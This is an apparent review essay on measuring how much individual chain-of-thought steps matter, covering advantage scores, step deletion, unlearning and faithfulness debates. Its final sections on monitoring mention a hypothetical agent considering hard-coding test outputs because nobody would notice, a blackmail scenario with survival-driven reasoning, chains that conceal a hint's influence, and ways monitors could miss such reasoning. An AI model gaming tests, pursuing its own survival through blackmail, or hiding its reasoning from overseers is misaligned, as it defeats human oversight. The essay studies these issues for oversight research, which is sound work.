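Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. Let V(t) be the probability that the model reaches the final answer of the original chain if it continues freely after step t. The advantage of step t is

A(t) = V(t) − V(t − 1).

They also use a version with the correct answer instead of the original one. In one chain for a geometry problem, two steps begin with "Alternatively" and suggest checking for an error, the first in the problem setup and the second in the coordinates of point A. The first step leaves the probability unchanged. The second raises it from about 52% to 94%, and the model had made a sign error in those coordinates.

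The advantages of all the steps add up to the probability at the end of the chain minus the probability before the first step. If a model would give the same final answer in 97% of its attempts at a problem, the advantages in its chain add up to only 0.03. The steps that raise the probability can add more than 0.03 only if other steps lower it.

Du and colleagues switched off the long reasoning mode in three small Qwen3 models and had each model generate ten chains for each of 180 mathematics problems, or 1,800 chains per model. They added a smaller set from the 1.7-billion-parameter model with that mode on. They sampled 50 continuations after every step, so a chain of 100 steps requires about 5,000 continuations, each far longer than a forced answer.

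With fifty samples per step, comparing two neighbouring steps would reliably detect only changes of at least about 28 percentage points. Detecting a change of 10 points would take nearly 400 samples per step. Du and colleagues therefore assume that the probability stays level over several steps and then jumps, which lets them pool the samples on each side of a jump. They call a step consequential if they can attribute a jump to that step alone and there is at least a 95% probability that the jump is larger than 10 points.

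Only about 2% of the steps from the 1.7-billion-parameter model are consequential, and even fewer are with the long reasoning mode on. This is probably an undercount, since the method found only about half of the 15-point jumps in simulated data. When the simulated probability rose steadily over five steps, the method wrongly attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time, though such rises appear in only 4% to 13% of the real chains.

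Another explanation for the rarity concerns the models rather than the method. In some chains, from the first step to the last, the model was already more likely than not to reach the correct answer, so no step had much left to add. With the long reasoning mode on, the share of these chains rose from 24% to 61%.

Du and colleagues also tested whether consequential steps can be recognised from their text. Qwen3.6-27B, the best judge not trained for the task, scored far below the maximum that noise in the labels allows. Models trained for the task reached about half that maximum on chains with wrong answers but only 10% to 20% of it on chains with right answers. Readers may therefore find it as hard to spot a step with a high advantage as to predict the effect of deleting a step.

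### One step under every measure

The table applies the measures to step B, "500 − 100 = 400". As before, the numbers are invented. They assume a model that can divide 400 by 16 immediately but cannot also do the subtraction without writing it down.

| Measure | Result for step B | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out deletion | probability of 25 falls from 0.90 to 0.88 | Can the model answer at once from the other lines? |
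| Greedy deletion | deleted if tried before C, kept if tried after it | Does the step belong to one particular sufficient selection? |
| True-Thinking Score | 0.79 | Do the step's numbers affect an answer given right after it? |
| Probability of necessity and sufficiency | 0.30 | How often does the model fail if it has to take another route? |
| Resilience | 5 rounds | How persistently does the model return to this content? |
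| Effect without the content | correct answers fall from 98% to 70% | How do runs that never contain it turn out? |
| Advantage | 0.01 | Did writing the step change the model's chances? |

Leave-one-out deletion shows almost no effect because C repeats the 400 dollars. The True-Thinking Score is high because the model has to answer before it reaches C. Altering B lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.08 when A is intact and from 0.84 to 0.06 when A is altered, an average drop of 0.79.

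The advantage is low for a different reason. After adding up the gifts, this model nearly always does the subtraction next, so it reaches 25 in 97% of its continuations. Including B raises the figure to 98%. Du and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model evaluating a logical expression succeeds from any point in the chain. A step that computes part of the expression is logically necessary but has zero advantage. They do not regard this as a flaw, since the step adds nothing to what one could already predict about the model's answer.

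Both the probability of necessity and sufficiency and the effect without the content use runs that avoid the 400 dollars, so both reflect the model's worse performance in those runs. A score of 0.30 would keep B in the pruned chain at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5.

A step can also have a high advantage and still be removable. In the geometry problem, the model would often have gone on with the wrong sign if it had not become suspicious about point A. But once the chain contains the corrected coordinates and the calculation that follows from them, deleting the sentence that raised the suspicion would probably leave the answer unchanged. An editor could therefore drop that sentence to shorten the finished text, even though an explanation of how the model came to solve the problem should start with it.

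## What follows, and does not follow, from a step being removable

Some researchers treat removable steps as evidence that a chain of thought is unfaithful. Written out in full, their argument has four stages:

1. The model gives the same answer after the experimenter deletes a step.
2. So the model did not need the step.
3. So the step was decoration.
4. So the chain is unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

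*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* goes through all four. In one example, a man with bladder cancer develops ringing in the ears after chemotherapy, and Claude Opus picks the right option in two steps. It first infers from the symptoms that the drug was cisplatin, then describes how cisplatin acts on DNA and gives the answer. Deleting either step leaves the answer unchanged, so Basu and Chakraborty call the reasoning decorative. They add that regulators who require "meaningful information about the logic involved" need step-level tests like theirs.

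Others are more careful. Nikankin and colleagues write that steps that look significant but can be removed suggest "a form of unfaithfulness", and Chowdhury and Manocha don't draw that conclusion.

In the cisplatin example, the argument fails at the second stage because both steps name the drug and either can replace the other. The argument has other problems even when a chain contains no duplicate steps.

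### Needed for writing, not for reading

A step can become removable because the model has already used it to write a later step. In the five-step bike chain, the model needed the 100 dollars from step 1 to write the 400 in step 2, but it can answer from the finished chain without step 1. A forced answer shows which lines the model relies on when it reads the finished chain, but not what each line contributed to writing the next.

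To test whether step 1 affected the writing of step 2, an experimenter could give the model the problem and the opening "500 −", once with step 1 and once without, and compare the probability it assigns to 100 as the next number. If the probability drops from 0.99 to 0.40 without step 1, that step mattered for writing step 2, even though deleting it from the finished chain changes nothing.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose a measure that covers both kinds of dependence. For a problem q, steps A₁, …, Aₙ and an answer Y, the total dependence on earlier reasoning is

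D = Σ I(Aᵢ; A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁ | q) + I(Y; A₁, …, Aₙ | q).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Each term in the sum concerns the writing of one step, except the last, which concerns the answer. Deleting steps from a finished chain and forcing an answer gives evidence only about the last term. The measure can also miss dependence between steps. If the model writes step 1 identically every time, the mutual information between steps 1 and 2 is zero, even if the model could not write step 2 without step 1.

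A defender of the argument can reply that many removable steps have no later step that carries their result. Nothing in the bike chain depends on the final check, 16 × 25 = 400. Liu and colleagues graph which steps logically support which, and call a step off-path if no route leads from it to the answer. If a removable step is also off-path, the remaining text cannot be carrying its result, so the step is a much better candidate for decoration. But a step can prompt later text without logically supporting it. In the geometry problem from Du and colleagues, a suspicion about point A led the model to find its sign error, but the corrected coordinates do not follow from the suspicion.

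### Silent recomputation

Deleting a step removes it from the text but does not change the model's abilities, so the model may reconstruct the missing content while it produces the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls such experiments "inherently flawed" as tests of faithfulness.

Suppose the reasoning chain for the bike problem contains only the sum of the gifts and the model still answers 25. It has probably worked out the remaining 400 dollars internally. If so, it needed to do that calculation but did not need to write it down.

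There is some direct evidence that models do this. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that researchers replaced steps of a chain with placeholders and could still recover the missing content from the model's deeper layers. They did so with the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words. If a model computes the 400 when the line is missing, the line describes a calculation the model can carry out, which gives little reason to call the line unfaithful. Deletion cannot show whether the model also does the calculation when the line is present or just copies the number.

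Nikankin and colleagues keep only problems that the model mostly gets wrong without a chain. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that the model can't reliably solve the whole problem silently. But a model that fails to do three operations in a row silently may still manage any one of them. Greedy deletion removes lines until the remaining gaps are about as wide as the model can bridge, so the size of the core partly measures how much the model can do between two lines.

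Some problems also pass the filter by chance. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem in a set without a chain, about a third of those problems will still count as needing one.

The best reply is that recomputation matters in its own right, at least to someone who relies on the chain for oversight. If the model can do a calculation without writing it down, it could leave that calculation out of the chain, whether or not it does so today. This is a good reason to run deletion experiments, since they would measure how much the model could leave unwritten. However, recomputing a missing step is evidence of what the model can do without text, not evidence that the text it wrote was false.

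### Text with gaps

A chain with missing sentences may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's answer could be a reaction to the gap. Researchers encountered this problem well before reasoning models existed. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word that seemed least important from an input, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They called this input reduction and applied it to reading comprehension, questions about images, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

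Often only one or two words were left. One question, paired with a passage that contained the answer, asked what Tesla had spent Astor's money on. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

People understood little of these reduced inputs. Their reading comprehension score fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%. When they had to choose between a reduced input and one of the same length with words deleted at random, they chose each about half the time.

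In another example, the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gave the practice sites of two teams. The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, a person could not know which team was meant, but the model's confidence stayed at around 0.9. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since nothing in training had taught the models to be unsure about fragments. They then trained the models to be uncertain on reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, and the average reduced reading-comprehension question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, which is better but still very short.

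A core could be a remnant of this kind. The model would then answer correctly from it for reasons unrelated to the argument in the full chain, so we would learn little about the deleted steps from its success. A model might also fail only because the gap disrupted its reasoning.

A failure after deletion more likely reflects missing content than an unfamiliar format, since later work found that models can still use heavily altered chains. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that shuffling the lines of a chain lowers reasoning models' accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing every letter from a mathematical chain, which leaves only numbers and symbols, lowers it by 1.3 points. When the words are shuffled, models keep 62% to 89% of their accuracy on AIME 2025, and only shuffling the tokens brings it close to zero.

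The same results make success harder to interpret. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* describes the models as extracting answers, and a model can find a stated result in almost any arrangement of lines. Disorder may do more harm when the core contains no stated results.

Attainability offers only limited protection against meaningless remnants. The score comes from the same model whose reaction to odd text is in doubt, and because it averages over all tokens, one abrupt jump barely lowers it. Keeping only problems that need a chain helps more. In the study by Nikankin and colleagues, models mostly fail with no steps and succeed with the core, so the core must be supplying something. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, always left the passage or image in place, so a model might have given the same answer with no question at all. The review task in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*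 also lacks this safeguard, because the whole review stays in the prompt.

Chowdhury and Manocha found that cores also work for other models, and much better than random selections of the same length. This makes it less likely that cores work only because of a quirk of one network, though models with similar training may share quirks. Giving cores to people, as Feng and colleagues did with their reduced questions, would be a stricter check.

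### Unneeded steps and unused steps

Even if none of these objections applies and the model did not need a step, it may still have used that step. Someone who reads a phone number from a note may also know it by heart, and could still dial it without the note.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) precisely defines two kinds of reasoning for a simple chain with a problem, one intermediate expression and a solution. In perfect step-by-step reasoning, the solution depends only on the intermediate expression, while in perfect skip-step reasoning it depends only on the problem. Both can produce the same correct chain, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the chain is genuine reasoning or an explanation after the fact.

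If the model still answers correctly after an expression is deleted from its reasoning, it may have ignored the expression all along, or it may have gone back to the problem only because the expression was gone. Deletion cannot fully distinguish these two cases. Replacing the expression with a different one is more informative, because a model that reasons step by step will follow the replacement.

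The best evidence for idle steps comes from tracking a model's answer as it reasons, rather than from deleting steps. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of the answer at the end of each step in chains from several families of reasoning model. A model typically moves from changing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often within a single step and well before its reasoning ends. The steps after this boundary leave the probability unchanged. Stopping the models there shortened chains by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance. The earlier objections are weak against this method because it leaves no gaps in the text and the answer is already settled.

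Many steps after the boundary are probably checks, however, and a check that finds no mistake should not change the answer. If the reasoning in the bike problem had arrived at 24 weeks, the check would have given 16 × 24 = 384, and the model might have started again. To test whether a check can change the answer, an experimenter has to give it an error to catch.

Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers that come before a check. In one of their two examples, the model uses the correct check and recovers the right answer. In the other, it does not use an equally correct check and gives the wrong answer. So some checks do not affect the answer, but neither deletion nor a flat probability curve can show which ones.

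An unchanged answer can also hide a good deal of work. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates errors in a chain that the model bypasses from those it corrects and those that carry through to the answer:

| Position of the error | Bypassed | Corrected | Carried through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 37.2% | 29.3% | 33.5% |
| Middle | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.4% |
| Late | 53.9% | 23.6% | 22.5% |

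When an early error did not carry through, the model had corrected it in 44% of cases. A model that corrects a step has evidently processed it. Task difficulty mattered more than the error's position. Among late errors with three or four steps remaining, 38.1% carried through on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 4.8% on GSM8K.

### Idle steps and unfaithful chains

Waste and dishonesty are different faults, so it is a mistake to treat an unused step as a false report, as in the last stage of the argument. Liu and colleagues score the two faults separately, as inefficiency and unfaithfulness. A chain is unfaithful to the extent that its steps depend on earlier text other than the steps that logically support them. It is inefficient to the extent that the dependence goes into off-path steps. If a model follows a detour and writes it down, the chain is faithful but inefficient.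 Cutting the detour would make the chain more efficient but a less accurate record of how the model reasoned.

In mathematical problems and questions that combine several facts, neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was correct. An experiment that records only whether the answer stays correct after a step is removed is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of faithfulness. Unfaithfulness at the answer was, however, associated with greater uncertainty.

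A chain can also be unfaithful even when none of its steps can be removed. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model that receives a misleading hint and switches to the hinted answer, while its chain stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. The hint has affected the answer directly, bypassing the chain. Deletion might expose this case, since the model would still give the hinted answer with the whole chain removed. But Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that a hint the chain never mentions can also affect the answer partly through the chain's text. Every line might then be necessary for the answer, and the chain would pass a deletion test even though it conceals the hint.

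Zaman and Srivastava would call such a chain incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can include everything that influenced a large network. They sampled many chains for each question to see whether any would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B had a probability close to 0.9 of mentioning it at least once in 16 chains. When the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting, sampling more chains hardly helped. The result for the professor's opinion fits incompleteness, while the result for formatting looks more like a real failure to disclose. In both cases something is missing from the chain, and deleting the steps that are present is an indirect way to look for it.

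A weaker version of the fourth stage holds up. Readers assume that a line which looks important was important, and removable calculations show that this assumption is often wrong. A chain can therefore mislead readers about which lines its answer rests on, even if every line is true and the model used them all. This is close to what Nikankin and colleagues mean by a form of unfaithfulness, and it describes their data fairly, but it gives no reason to think that the model reached its answer in some other way.

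### Erasing a step from the model

Tutek and colleagues designed a test that prevents silent recomputation by removing a step's content from the model's parameters. (Tutek and Yonatan Belinkov, two of the researchers, later worked on the deletion study with Nikankin.) They call what it measures parametric faithfulness. The test works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with a chain and again without one. The test covers only questions on which the two answers agree.
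2. Further training makes one sentence of the chain less probable. A penalty keeps the model's behaviour on sentences from other chains close to what it was, and the training changes only a part of each layer that seems to store facts.
3. The altered model answers the question without a chain. If its answer differs from the original, the sentence counts as faithful.

They repeat steps 2 and 3 for each sentence, starting from the original model every time. A chain counts as faithful if at least one of its sentences does.

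The erasure was incomplete but fairly precise. It lowered the probability of the target sentences by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and question set. On 20 other questions from the same set, the altered models kept 95% to 99% of their answers, and their scores on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 points.

The table shows the percentage of chains that count as faithful. The second figure in each cell comes from a test on the text, in which another model inserts a mistake into a step.

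| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

Unlearning identified more chains as faithful than the text-based test did in 12 of the 16 comparisons. This may be partly because unlearning tries every sentence in a chain and needs only one success. If the text-based test inserted just one mistake per chain, it had fewer chances to succeed.

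These figures directly challenge the four-stage argument because the first step selected only questions that the model answers the same way without any chain. The whole chain is therefore removable in every case and, by the argument, should be decoration. Yet after the model lost the content of a single sentence, its answer changed in 22% to 71% of cases. In those cases the model apparently relied on what the sentence stated, even though it did not need to see it written down.

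The evidence has two weaknesses. Some sentences state the answer, and training a model against such a sentence can directly lower the probability of that answer, even if the sentence played no part in the reasoning. Tutek and colleagues also report that chains written after unlearning supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of cases, and take this as a sign of a deep change. But they had selected cases in which the altered model's answer changed both with and without a chain, so the new chains could be expected to support a different answer.

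An unchanged answer after unlearning is as ambiguous as one after deletion. Tutek and colleagues note that the unlearning may have missed its target, the model may have had another valid route to the answer, or the chain may have been unfaithful, so they treat their percentages as lower bounds. Redundancy inside the network can make this test fail, just as redundancy in the text makes leave-one-out deletion fail.

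Unlearning also cannot simply replace deletion. It requires the model to give the same answer with and without a chain, but the filter used by Nikankin and colleagues removes most problems where this happens, so the two methods cover almost entirely different questions. Facts are also easier to erase than arithmetic. Thoroughly unlearning "500 − 100 = 400" might require damaging the model's ability to subtract.

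Neither method picks out the steps that people would choose. In a study of 100 cases, participants rated how well a step supported the answer, and their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the step.

Zaman and Srivastava applied unlearning to chains that did not mention a hint, and also ran a simpler test that replaces the whole chain with three dots. Unlearning applies only where the model gives the same answer without a chain. By that test, at least half of the eligible chains from Llama-3.2-3B contained a faithful step. Gemma-3-4B scored lower on unlearning and higher on the dots test. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no single metric captures faithfulness. Some disagreement between these two tests is expected, because when the answer is the same without a chain, replacing the chain with dots will usually not change it.

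### Should monitors read only the core?

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the core may be a more informative target for monitoring than the full chain. There is a reasonable case for this. A monitor that reads a chain of 200 sentences may focus on lines that had no influence on the result, and Zhao and colleagues warn that inspecting such lines can give a misleading view of the computation. The core would also exclude reassuring remarks that have no effect on what the model does. In Chowdhury and Manocha's experiments, a simple classifier distinguished correct chains from incorrect ones better when it used activations from the core rather than the whole chain.

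Information that does not affect the answer is often still useful to a monitor. The steps from GPT-OSS-20B that Nikankin and colleagues label removable include "But we must check: Did we compute correctly?" and "Wait sign: -4xy?". Someone deciding how far to trust the result would want to see both.

A search for the core can delete statements of intention in the same way. Suppose a coding agent writes that it could make the tests pass by hard-coding the expected outputs, that nobody would notice, and that it will repair the function instead. The repaired function is the same without the first two remarks, so the search would delete them, even though they are the part of the chain that the agent's developers would most want to read. In the blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues studied, statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no measurable effect on the final decision,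 so a core might well omit them.

The core also has no obvious definition in such a case. Nikankin and colleagues define importance by whether the model still reaches the correct answer, and a decision about blackmail has no correct answer in their sense. One could use the model's own action as the reference, as Chowdhury and Manocha do with its own answer, but one would then have to decide when two differently worded emails count as the same action. The resulting core would cover only what the model did, not what it considered and rejected. All of the evidence from Nikankin and colleagues comes from mathematics problems that the model solved correctly, whereas a monitor is mainly for cases where something has gone wrong.

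Monitoring only the core would not save time or computation either. A monitoring model can read a whole chain in one pass, while a greedy search for the core needs the finished answer and then hundreds of tests, each with several sampled answers. The probes that predict importance from activations would be much faster than this search and could run while the model is still writing. But they are wrong about one time in five on mathematics, even on a test set that leaves out the unclear cases, and a monitor that skipped every step they classified as removable would miss some important ones.

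A core of sufficient steps is more useful after a monitor has read the full chain and raised an alarm. Investigators then have a specific action to explain and time for a slow search, so they can delete steps to find out which parts of the text were enough to produce that action. They would still need the deleted steps to learn what else the model had considered.
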